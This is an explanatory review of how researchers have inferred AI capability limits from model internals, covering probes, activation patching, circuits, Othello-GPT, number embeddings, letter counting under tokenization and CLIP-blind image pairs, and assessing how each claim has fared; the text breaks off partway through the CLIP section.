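# Capability limits inferred from the internals of AI models, and how they have fared

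## What it means to infer a limit from a model's internals

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability read and alter the activity inside neural networks to learn how the networks arrive at their outputs. Most of their findings explain how a model does something. Some have also served as evidence that a model, or a whole kind of model, cannot do something.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how language models complete two-step prompts such as "the spouse of the performer of Imagine is" in *Hopping Too Late*. The model has to identify John Lennon before it can identify Yoko Ono. They found that the models resolved the first fact in their early layers and looked up the second in later layers, which may lack the necessary knowledge. They wrote that this could point to "an inherent limitation of the transformer architecture", the design most large language models share.

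The experiments covered six models. The suggested limitation would cover every transformer, including those that nobody had trained yet.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces attempts to establish what neural networks cannot compute back to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions particular network designs could and could not represent. Their results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent hope that researchers could one day identify all of a model's components, find none related to bioweapons, and predict from this that the model probably cannot teach anyone to make them. Researchers call this idea enumerative safety. It would base a safety assurance on a claim about what a model cannot do,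 so it matters how often such claims turn out to be true.

### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text. "Mary" is a single token for many models, while a rarer name may take several. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a closely studied model from 2019, has 12 layers.

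Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", certain heads at the last position copy the name "Mary" from the beginning. The MLP works on each position separately and consists of neurons, units that respond to patterns in their input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the made-up example of a neuron that responds to "Nobel" followed by "Peace" and raises the score of "Prize". Heads and MLPs add their results to a running total, which later layers take as input.

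A forward pass runs the input through all of a model's layers once and produces one output token. During a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so layer 10 can't use a result that first appears in layer 20. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence in one pass, and many claims about capability limits start from this fact.

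Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, relaxes this limit. For instance, a model might write "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, and his spouse is" before giving the name. Each written token becomes part of the input to the next pass, where it is available to the lowest layers. An explanation of a single pass therefore does not establish what the model can do over many passes. Sharkey and colleagues note that capabilities often span several sequential steps, but mechanistic research has mostly studied predictions at a single step.

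### Probes, patching and circuits

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a model's internal activations. For example, they might record layer 6 activations for a thousand sentences and train a probe to tell from them whether the subject of each sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information in some form, but the model may not use it. The probe may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that, without proper experimental design, many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

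Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The experimenter replaces some of the model's activations with those from another input and observes how the output changes. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one layer's activations with the saved ones. If the score of "Rome" falls and the score of "Paris" rises, that layer's activations carried information about the landmark. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the test does not pick out components that handle English grammar.

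Swapping activity from a working prompt into a failing one shows which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse swap shows which are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two swaps can identify different components. If either of two components is enough by itself, disrupting one of them changes nothing, so an experimenter who used only the reverse swap, one component at a time, would miss both.

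A circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for most of its behaviour on one task. The standard example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit consists of 26 attention heads that together carry out a simple procedure. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the name that remains.

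Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour on a task that a circuit reproduces by itself. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compute it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the gap between the scores of the right and the wrong answer, G is the full model, C is the circuit running with everything else disabled, and ∅ is the model with the circuit's own components disabled. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the baseline. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio without the baseline term. The gap was 3.56 for the whole of GPT-2 small and smaller by 0.46 for their circuit, which gives 87%.

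That number depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) remeasured the same circuit using different ways of disabling the rest, and some gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

Wang and colleagues also found that disabling all the heads that copy the name to the output reduced performance by only 5%, because other heads, which do not normally do this job, took over. The model therefore had a second way to perform the task besides the usual one they had described. Anyone who concludes that a model cannot do something because the mechanism they found cannot do it has to rule out such backups.

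### Four scopes of a limit claim

A limit claim is a statement that a model, a training method or an architecture cannot do a task, drawn from evidence about its internals. The same words, "transformers can't do this", can carry any of four scopes:

1. This model as prompted: it fails on inputs of the kind tested.
2. This model after any elicitation: it still fails after prompting, examples or light fine-tuning (a short round of further training) meant to bring out what it can already do.
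3. This training method: every model that developers train in this way will fail.
4. This architecture at any size: no setting of the weights, in a network however large, would succeed.

The difference between the first two resembles the distinction between competence and performance in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). Competence is having a capability, and performance is successfully exercising it. The paper cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", so one failed prompt doesn't rule out the capability.

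In an invented example, researchers give a small model the prompt "Today is Monday. In 12 days it will be" and vary the number. The model has to answer in a single forward pass. It is nearly always right up to 30 days and guesses beyond that. The researchers find neurons that each fire for one particular number and raise the score of the matching weekday. They confirm this role by patching. When they replace these neurons' activity on the 12-day prompt with their activity on the 10-day prompt, the model's answer changes from Saturday to Thursday. No such neuron exists for any number above 30, and nothing in the model seems to divide by seven. The model has memorised a table of answers that stops at 30 days.

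This is good evidence for the first scope. It explains why the model fails at 45 days and predicts failure at 46, but the prediction holds only for prompts like those in the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching supports no claims about behaviour outside the prompts used. Rai and colleagues measured how much this matters by writing variants of the same task that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, looking for a circuit on each variant, and testing it on the others. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, only 43 had circuits that carried over in both directions, while 86 had circuits that carried over in one direction only, and 7 in neither. A question about "six weeks and three days from Monday" might well use different components from a question about 45 days.

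The weekday finding is weak evidence about the second scope. The researchers never ran the model with ten solved examples in the prompt, or after fine-tuning it on a few hundred sums, and either might activate components that were idle before. According to Sharkey and colleagues, predicting which capabilities better prompting or fine-tuning could elicit is still an open problem in the field.

The third scope needs different evidence. The model's training text may have rarely involved counting more than a month ahead, so a table was all the model needed. The same training procedure, applied to text full of larger numbers, might have produced a model that divides. To attribute the limit to the procedure, one would have to study several models that differ in their data and size, and preferably also explain why the procedure leads away from the general solution.

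The finding gives almost no support to the fourth scope, because the table comes from one setting of the weights and a claim about the architecture covers every setting. A single counterexample would refute such a claim, and it could be built without training. Miller and colleagues ran some of their tests on tiny transformers whose weights were compiled from a short program. There is already reason to expect a counterexample here, since counting weekdays is a form of modular addition, where sums wrap round after a fixed number. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition using a Fourier transform, a solution that researchers understood only in retrospect. Establishing a limit at this scope requires a mathematical argument about every network of the given design, which inspecting a trained model cannot supply.

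Most published interpretability research interprets one fixed model on one fixed task, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) observes. Sharkey and colleagues consider it an open question how far findings generalise to other models.

Whatever its scope, a claim about a model's limits must also specify whether the model may use written steps. A model that cannot answer a question in one forward pass may still be able to answer it by writing out intermediate steps.

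### Outcome labels and the choice of cases

Each case in the following sections receives one of five labels, according to what later evidence did to the claimed limit.

| Label | Meaning | In the weekday example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the same model | The model studied had the ability or information all along | With solved examples in the prompt, the same model answers correctly for 45 days |
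| Outgrown | True of the model studied, false of a later or differently trained one under the same conditions | A successor answers correctly in one forward pass |
| Worked round | Models now do the task by other means, such as written steps or tools, while the internal limit may remain | The model first writes that 45 is 42 plus 3, or calls a calendar program |
| Standing | The limit still holds, as far as published tests show | Larger and retrained models still fail beyond some number when they must answer at once |
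| Undecided | The published evidence does not settle whether the limit holds | A successor answers correctly, but may have memorised a longer table |

A limit can be "outgrown" even if the original experiment was sound. The first weekday model still has a table that ends at 30, but the finding has failed to extend to other models. "Worked round" is the label most open to dispute, because it depends on the condition about written steps. Someone who wants to know whether a product will give the right weekday can regard the limit as gone, but it still matters to someone who wants to know what a model can work out without writing anything down.

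A case qualifies if it meets three requirements. There must be evidence about a model's internal computation or representations. The researchers who produced that evidence, or prominent readers of their work, must have inferred a capability limit from it. Later evidence must also support or undermine that inference.

The first requirement excludes failures that appear only in outputs. If the weekday researchers had only counted wrong answers above 30 and concluded that the model could not do the task, their claim would belong to the much larger literature on benchmarks. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish a narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic", which requires causal evidence about a model's intermediate representations, from a broad one that covers any description of a model's internals. Both exclude tests that only compare inputs with outputs. This requirement follows the broad meaning,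 so a probing result counts even if nobody confirmed it by patching. A note marks cases as borderline if they meet a requirement only in part, for example because the internal evidence is slight or the limit is implied more than stated.

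## When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is the simplest internal evidence that a model lacks something, but it shows only that a probe of that kind, with that much training, couldn't read the distinction from that layer and position using those labels. Suppose a probe at layer 6 does no better than chance at telling singular subjects from plural ones. The model may still hold that information at the position of the verb, or only from layer 9 onwards. It may also hold it in a form that the probe is too simple to decode, or sort sentences into categories that differ from the researchers' own.

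### Present and usable information

In information theory, mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, however hard it may be to work out the connection. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the drawback with encrypted messages. They have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't break the cipher. The paper's alternative counts only what a specified set of readers can extract:

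I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Here Z could be a model's activations, Y the property of interest, and V the set of all linear probes. H_V(Y) is the lowest uncertainty about Y that any probe in V can achieve without Z as input, and H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest that any can achieve with it.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A non-linear probe has at least one layer of neurons between the activations and its output, so it can respond to combinations of activations. If every linear probe fails to find a property, the information about it that is usable by linear probes is close to zero, but the total information about it may still be large. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes this point about any representation that encodes a property in a highly non-linear form.

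The model's later layers are also non-linear, so they may be able to use information that no linear probe can extract. A failed linear probe therefore does not show that the model can't use the information. The same caution applies to claims that image embeddings lose visual detail or that tokenization hides letters from the model.

### Control tasks

A more flexible probe misses less, but it can more easily learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the probes again. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity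 as a probe's accuracy on the parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Barez and colleagues write in their review that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe relied on the relevant structure or on spurious features.

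The check can also reveal learning that accuracy alone would miss. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. By that measure, the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words, while the probe on ELMo had to use something the model had learned.

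Simple probes were the most selective, but they missed some information. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned both kinds of probe for selectivity, a more flexible probe reached 92.8% accuracy on a task about sentence structure, compared with 91.0% for the best simple one.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this design. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in the control task it always has the same label. The control task is therefore best solved by pure memorisation, which makes it a poor imitation of a language task.

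### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on move sequences from 20 million random legal games. The model, Othello-GPT, was given only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers retrained the model without the games that began with one of them, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so it had not just memorised games.

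Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on 20.4% to 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer. On an untrained copy of the network they were wrong on 26.7% to 28.9%, so training seemed to have added little. From these results alone, a reader could have concluded that the model doesn't track the board.

Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the seventh layer. On the untrained network their lowest error rate was 25.4%, so the probes could not have been computing the board by themselves. The researchers also altered the activations so that the probe's output was a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. They concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

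Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained model with different labels. Their linear probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), instead of as "black" or "white". The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% that the non-linear probe reached with the old labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same result, with accuracies between 90.8% and 99.5% depending on the layer.

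Some algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let a be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "theirs", and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc is then a × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white. Suppose the activations contain a and t separately. A linear probe for colour computes w₁a + w₂t + b, which has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

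- Black discs have a = t = 1 or a = t = −1. This requires w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, and adding the two gives b > 0.
- White discs have a = 1, t = −1 or a = −1, t = 1. This requires w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, and adding the two gives b < 0.

No choice of weights satisfies both, however much data the probe gets. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" only has to read a. The colour probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total. If it got all of these right and guessed the colour of every disc, it would score about 76%, close to what both teams measured.

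Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this representation. They changed a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

The two teams disagreed about the form of a representation, and neither claimed that Othello-GPT was unable to do something. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their results "do not contradict" the earlier ones. Some researchers have since interpreted the model's board tracking as a collection of heuristics, which is a dispute about how it computes the board. The case therefore has no outcome label, but it shows how easily a failed probe could have led to a false claim of a limit.

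### Numbers beyond the training range

In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019), Wallace, Wang and colleagues inferred a capability limit from probe results. They tested whether embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a model, capture the size of numerals such as "71". They took embeddings from the early language models ELMo and BERT, and from the older word-vector methods GloVe and word2vec. One set of probes was trained to recover a number's value from its embedding, and another to pick the largest of five numbers.

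The probes did well on new numbers from their training range. Given five numbers between 0 and 99, the probe on ELMo picked the largest 98% of the time and the one on BERT 95%. Wallace and colleagues then trained probes on numbers from 0 to 150 and tested them on larger ones. Between 151 and 160, accuracy was 65% for ELMo, 35% for BERT and 19% for GloVe, compared with 20% for guessing. Between 151 and 200, ELMo's accuracy fell to 38%. They concluded that "it is difficult for neural models to extrapolate beyond the values seen during training".

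The limit of 150 applied only to the probe's training data, not to the text from which ELMo and GloVe learned. Wallace and colleagues' other results show that the embeddings of larger numbers did contain information about their size. When they trained a probe on numbers up to 9,999, it recovered the values of new ones from ELMo's embeddings with a typical error of 62, compared with 2,883 for random vectors. The error for BERT was 432, so its embeddings were less precise but still contained substantial information about size.

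The researchers also had behavioural evidence. A question-answering system scored 67.7 out of 100 on questions about the largest or smallest quantity in a passage, but only 32.0 after they multiplied the numbers in the passages by 11 to 100. They then trained it on additional passages, multiplying the numbers by up to 10 and adding up to 20. This doubled its score on such questions in test passages with larger changes, where the numbers were multiplied by 11 to 20 and increased by 21 to 40. More varied training data can therefore reduce the failure to extrapolate.

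Later work has revised earlier conclusions about how precisely models represent numbers. Earlier probes recovered numbers only roughly from models' learned embeddings. According to *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025), a common inference was that these embeddings are inherently unreliable for exact quantities and that this causes errors in arithmetic. But the earlier probes did not use the wave-like patterns that other research had found in number embeddings.

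Kadlčík and colleagues built a probe around these patterns. It compares each embedding with a fixed table of sine and cosine values for every integer from 0 to 999 and chooses the integer that fits best. The table includes integers absent from the probe's training, so the probe can identify those too. It achieved near-perfect accuracy on most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested and consistently beat linear regression. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so its success depended on structure in the original embeddings.

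The inference that these embeddings are too imprecise was therefore wrong about the same models. The case is borderline because Kadlčík and colleagues describe that inference as the general impression left by earlier work and quote no one who stated it as a firm limit. They did find that some errors coincide with poorly encoded numbers. In Llama 3 1B, they adjusted the embeddings of four numbers that the probe had misread, and the error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

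The new probe performed poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings lack the wave pattern. Yet that model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so it would have been a mistake to treat the probe's failure as evidence of a limit.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to every layer of six models and to numbers in ordinary sentences, such as sentences from recipes and medical text. Accuracy exceeded 90% in most settings. Probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but the reverse was not true. A researcher who had only the probes trained on arithmetic could have wrongly concluded that models lose track of numbers in prose.

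Wallace and colleagues' claim about extrapolation is undecided, because none of this work repeats their test. Kadlčík and colleagues tested their probe on held-out numbers from within the training range, and the probe can't give an answer above 999. The claim is also a borderline case of a capability limit, since much of the evidence concerns what a probe could learn rather than what the language models could do.

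### Physical common sense

Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) made a much stronger claim the same year. Their paper, *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, tested whether language models connect objects, their properties and their affordances (the actions people perform with them). People readily infer that something they can plug in uses electricity. Text seldom states such links because they are obvious, so a model that learns only from text might never learn them.

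Annotators judged which of 50 properties applied to each of 1,024 objects in photographs, and named the most common actions for each object. The models had to decide whether two words were compatible: an object and a property, an object and an action, or an action and a property. Forbes and colleagues trained a small network on top of the fixed representations from ELMo and the older word vectors, but fine-tuned the whole of BERT. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of compatible pairs it finds, and have a maximum of 1.

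BERT scored 0.88 on objects and actions, above a human expert's 0.80, but 0.37 on actions and properties. When rare properties counted as much as common ones, BERT scored 0.25, random guessing 0.26 and the expert 0.67.

Forbes and colleagues then examined whether the model did better on properties that appear more often in text, and found no correlation. From this they concluded that the neural models of the time faced a fundamental limit in reasoning about the physical world, and that overcoming it would take "only new designs—not more data".

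The evidence was too thin for a claim of that scope. The frequency analysis compared common and rare words within one model, which does not show what a model trained on more text would do. The task was also ambiguous, because its labels came from particular objects in photographs, but neither the model nor the expert was told which object an action belonged to. When Forbes and colleagues pooled all the decisions, the expert scored only 0.40 on just 50 examples, barely above BERT. They also fine-tuned the whole of BERT, so its result is closer to a behavioural test than to a probe, which makes this another borderline case.

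Larger models trained on text soon did better on related tasks. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Patel and Pavlick tested whether models could connect words such as "left" and "north" to positions in a small world drawn with text characters. They showed the models how some of the words mapped onto this world, then tested them on other words. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), smaller models failed to generalise, but GPT-3, the largest, succeeded even after the researchers rotated the world. It also did well on a similar test with colours. Patel and Pavlick suggested that models trained only on text may learn enough conceptual structure that a few examples can connect it to the world.

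This counts against the idea that only a new design could help, since size made the difference between success and failure. But the task was different, because these models had to learn what words refer to from examples in the prompt, while Forbes and colleagues tested whether models knew which properties an action implies.

Gurnee and Tegmark used probes again in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of places and of dated items, such as songs and books, through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activations. *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they compared the linear probes with non-linear ones and concluded that the models represent space linearly.

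*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses their data but searches the activations for smooth functions of the year that a linear probe can read, as well as the year itself. This lets the method trace a curved representation. In Llama 2 7B, it recovers structure for time from 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020, and for space from 17,381 places in the mainland United States.

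The comparison with Forbes and colleagues is loose here too. Text often states where a city is or when a song came out, so a model can learn these facts without inferring anything that writers leave unsaid. The results show that text alone can produce internal representations of the physical world, but they don't test whether a model can infer properties from actions.

Two recent benchmarks come closer to that step, although both test only models' answers, not their internals. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) sets tasks where the usual tool, such as a saucepan, is missing and the model has to choose an unrelated object with suitable properties, such as weight and flatness. Relying on word associations would lead the model away from the right answer.

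In *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026), Jiang, Yang and colleagues had models play a version of Twenty Questions in which they identify an action that a hidden object allows. The models ask yes-or-no questions about the object's physical properties, so they can't infer the answer from its name. Across 1,009 games with 454 objects, models failed to ask questions that separated the remaining options as a game went on. This may reflect poor planning as much as poor physical knowledge, because a model could know what every property implies and still choose its questions badly.

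None of these studies reruns the 2019 task on a newer model. Forbes and colleagues' claim is still undecided. The GPT-3 results weaken the part about new designs, but current models still fall short on the 2026 benchmark when they have to reason from physical properties.

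## When the input encoding seems to hide the answer: letters in tokens and details in images

Some claimed limits are based on how a model's input is encoded. Before a language model processes text or an image, a separate program or network converts it into tokens or lists of numbers. If this conversion discards information that a task requires, no later layer can recover it, however large the model is, so the limit would apply to every model with the same encoding.

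This argument only works if the encoding makes two inputs with different answers identical. Let e(x) be the encoded form of an input x, and f everything the model does with it afterwards. If e(x₁) = e(x₂), then f(e(x₁)) = f(e(x₂)) for every possible f, so the model gives both inputs the same answer and is wrong on at least one. For example, some versions of BERT convert all text to lower case first. "Polish" and "polish" then reach the model as the same input, and no training can teach it to tell from the word alone which one the writer typed.

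If e(x₁) and e(x₂) differ, some f gives them different outputs. A particular model may still fail to learn that f, but then the limit comes from the model or its training, not from the encoding. Showing that two encodings are similar therefore doesn't prove that the encoding imposes a limit.

### Letters inside tokens

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each one with a number. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives "st", "raw" and "berry" as the typical split of "strawberry". The model receives three numbers, and the number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the token contains two r's.

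Models became known for answering "two" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry", a question that Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, credit to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A common explanation was that models can't count letters because they receive text as tokens rather than letters. *StringLLM* (2024) makes a strong version of this claim, arguing that tokens don't contain enough information about characters and that the whole transformer architecture therefore "cannot effectively analyze character-level information".

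But two different spellings can't share the same sequence of tokens, because a decoding function converts tokens back into characters, as *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) describes. The numbers that represent tokens are arbitrary, so a model has to learn the spelling of each token as a separate fact, much as it learns the capital of each country. Once it has learned that "st" contains no r, "raw" one and "berry" two, it only has to add these counts to get the total for "strawberry".

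Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, measured how much of this models learn. They trained a probe for each letter of the alphabet to tell whether a token contained it, using the token's embedding before any layer had processed it. In each dataset, half of the tokens contained the letter. Forms of the same word, such as "berry" and "berries", were never split between the training and test data, so the probes could not succeed by recognising another form of a word they had already seen. The table shows average F1 scores out of 100, with scores for random embeddings as a control.

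| Source of embeddings | Trained embeddings | Random embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.4 | 47.3 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT (with capitals) | 78.5 | 47.1 |
| GloVe | 67.6 | 49.6 |

Larger models trained on more text generally did better, and GPT-J did best. But Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that RoBERTa may owe part of its lead over BERT to its tokenizer, which gives a word different tokens depending on whether a space precedes it.

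They also investigated how models could learn spelling from text that rarely spells anything out. Grammar provides some clues. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that recognises adverbs can often guess when a word has one. Probes given only grammatical features did better than the random control but worse than probes given the trained embeddings. Inconsistent tokenization provides another clue, because related strings can be split into different tokens that share letters.

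These probes tested only whether a letter was present, and counting the r's in "berry" requires more information than that. Kaushal and Mahowald cite an earlier study by Itzhak and Levy that tested RoBERTa on mapping whole words to their letters, such as "cat" to c, a and t. The study found that RoBERTa had access to this information.

### When spelling appears during training

Cosma, Rușeti and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, call tokenization a "fundamental limitation", but their experiments suggest that it mainly delays learning. They express the problem in terms of mutual information. A word W completely determines its letters C, so I(W; C) = H(C), the uncertainty about the letters before one knows the word. But a model learns from the surrounding text, which contains almost no information about spelling. Writers leave it out for the same reason they leave out obvious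 physical facts.

The researchers trained small transformers on 19 artificial tasks. Twelve of these required knowledge of letters, such as removing every "r" from a sentence or reversing each word. Each word was a random string of four, six or eight characters and had its own token. Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for much of training and then rose abruptly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer, and earlier when the network was wider. The table gives the training step at which the rise began for four-character tokens.

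| Vocabulary | 10 million parameters | 45 million | 150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | Not within 750,000 steps | 180,000 | 81,000 |
| 16,384 tokens | Not within 750,000 steps | 260,000 | 110,000 |

A wider network of the same design began learning to spell in about a ninth of the time that the smallest model had spent without success. Someone who had studied only the smallest model could have mistakenly concluded that tokenization prevents transformers from learning to spell. Cosma and colleagues used an accuracy threshold of only 0.5%, so the comparison is of when the ability first appeared, not when the model mastered it.

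They explain the delay with a model from percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join into a connected network. Here the links are between tokens and the characters they contain. The theory predicts that the delay grows in proportion to √(|V| × k), where |V| is the number of tokens and k is the number of characters in each. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore multiply the delay by √2 (about 1.41). In the table, it rises by factors of 1.44 and 1.36.

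Cosma and colleagues also gave the smallest model a component with access to the letters in each token. With 8,192 tokens, this version began to learn after 77,000 steps. On Wikipedia sentences split by the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers, the model without this component never learned which letters the tokens contained. Realistic text therefore makes the problem harder for very small models. None of the tasks involved counting, so the experiments are better evidence about learning to spell than about the "strawberry" question.

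### Counting with and without written steps

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models on strings of 4 to 10 characters and told them to reply with only the final number. GPT-4o correctly counted how often a given letter occurred 89.5% of the time, and the models averaged 77.3%. Models could therefore often count letters without writing out steps, though not reliably.

Uzan and Pinter then examined which words caused errors. If tokenization were the main cause, accuracy should depend strongly on how the tokenizer splits a word. But the average correlation between correct answers and the number of tokens was only −0.05, compared with −0.21 for word length and −0.31 for the number of times the letter occurred. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the number of tokens was 0.01.

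Tokenization mattered more when models had to locate a letter. On average, they found the position of its first occurrence in 43.6% of cases and of its last in 32.4%. GPT-4o did worse when the letter was inside a longer token, though the correlations were modest (about −0.25 on both tasks). This suggests that long tokens make it harder for a model to locate a letter, even if it can detect that the letter is there.

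Small models still do badly. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same count, usually "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. A model that usually answers "1" could score much higher on CharBench, which balanced its words by length but not by count. Some of the success there may therefore not come from counting.

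When a model writes out "S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y", the letters usually become separate tokens, which later passes can read directly. Spelling the word out should therefore prevent miscounting if hidden letters are the only cause. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* includes a transcript in which a standard model, asked to work step by step, spelled the word correctly, reported seeing one r, and then concluded that there were two. This is only one transcript, but hidden letters can't explain the error because the model had already written out the correct spelling.

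Leading models now answer the original question correctly, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), but its examples from November 2025 show that variants could still mislead ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini answered incorrectly when the question included an extra r in "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained models on the original question. A correct answer about "strawberry" is therefore weak evidence that a model can count letters in general. The examples are selected failures, so they don't establish an error rate, and they don't compare answers with and without written steps.

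Models can also write a short program to do the counting. They then only have to copy the word into the program, which doesn't require knowing its letters. *StringLLM* reports that fine-tuning three models improved their accuracy with this method by 39 to 57 percentage points on average across a range of string tasks. Mistral 7B's accuracy on random strings rose from 14% to 74%. Its low score before fine-tuning shows that access to letters was not the only obstacle, since the programs it wrote could already read them.

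The claim that models can't count letters because tokens hide them was wrong about the models it described. Models that receive only tokens had learned much of the spelling, and GPT-4o could usually count letters without writing them out. This is a borderline example of a limit inferred from model internals, because the claim rested mainly on the input format and wrong answers, with little evidence from inside the models. The weaker claim that tokenization makes spelling harder to learn has better support. *StochasTok* still names tokenization as a key factor in letter-counting failures, and proposes to reduce the problem by varying how the tokenizer splits words.

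### Image pairs with similar embeddings

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Many multimodal language models use CLIP's image encoder to process pictures, so a detail that the encoder discards would be unavailable to all of them.

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for such details by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text. They measured the cosine similarity between embeddings:

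cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They called these "CLIP-blind pairs" and inspected them for visible differences. In one pair, a dog faced left in the first image and right in the second.

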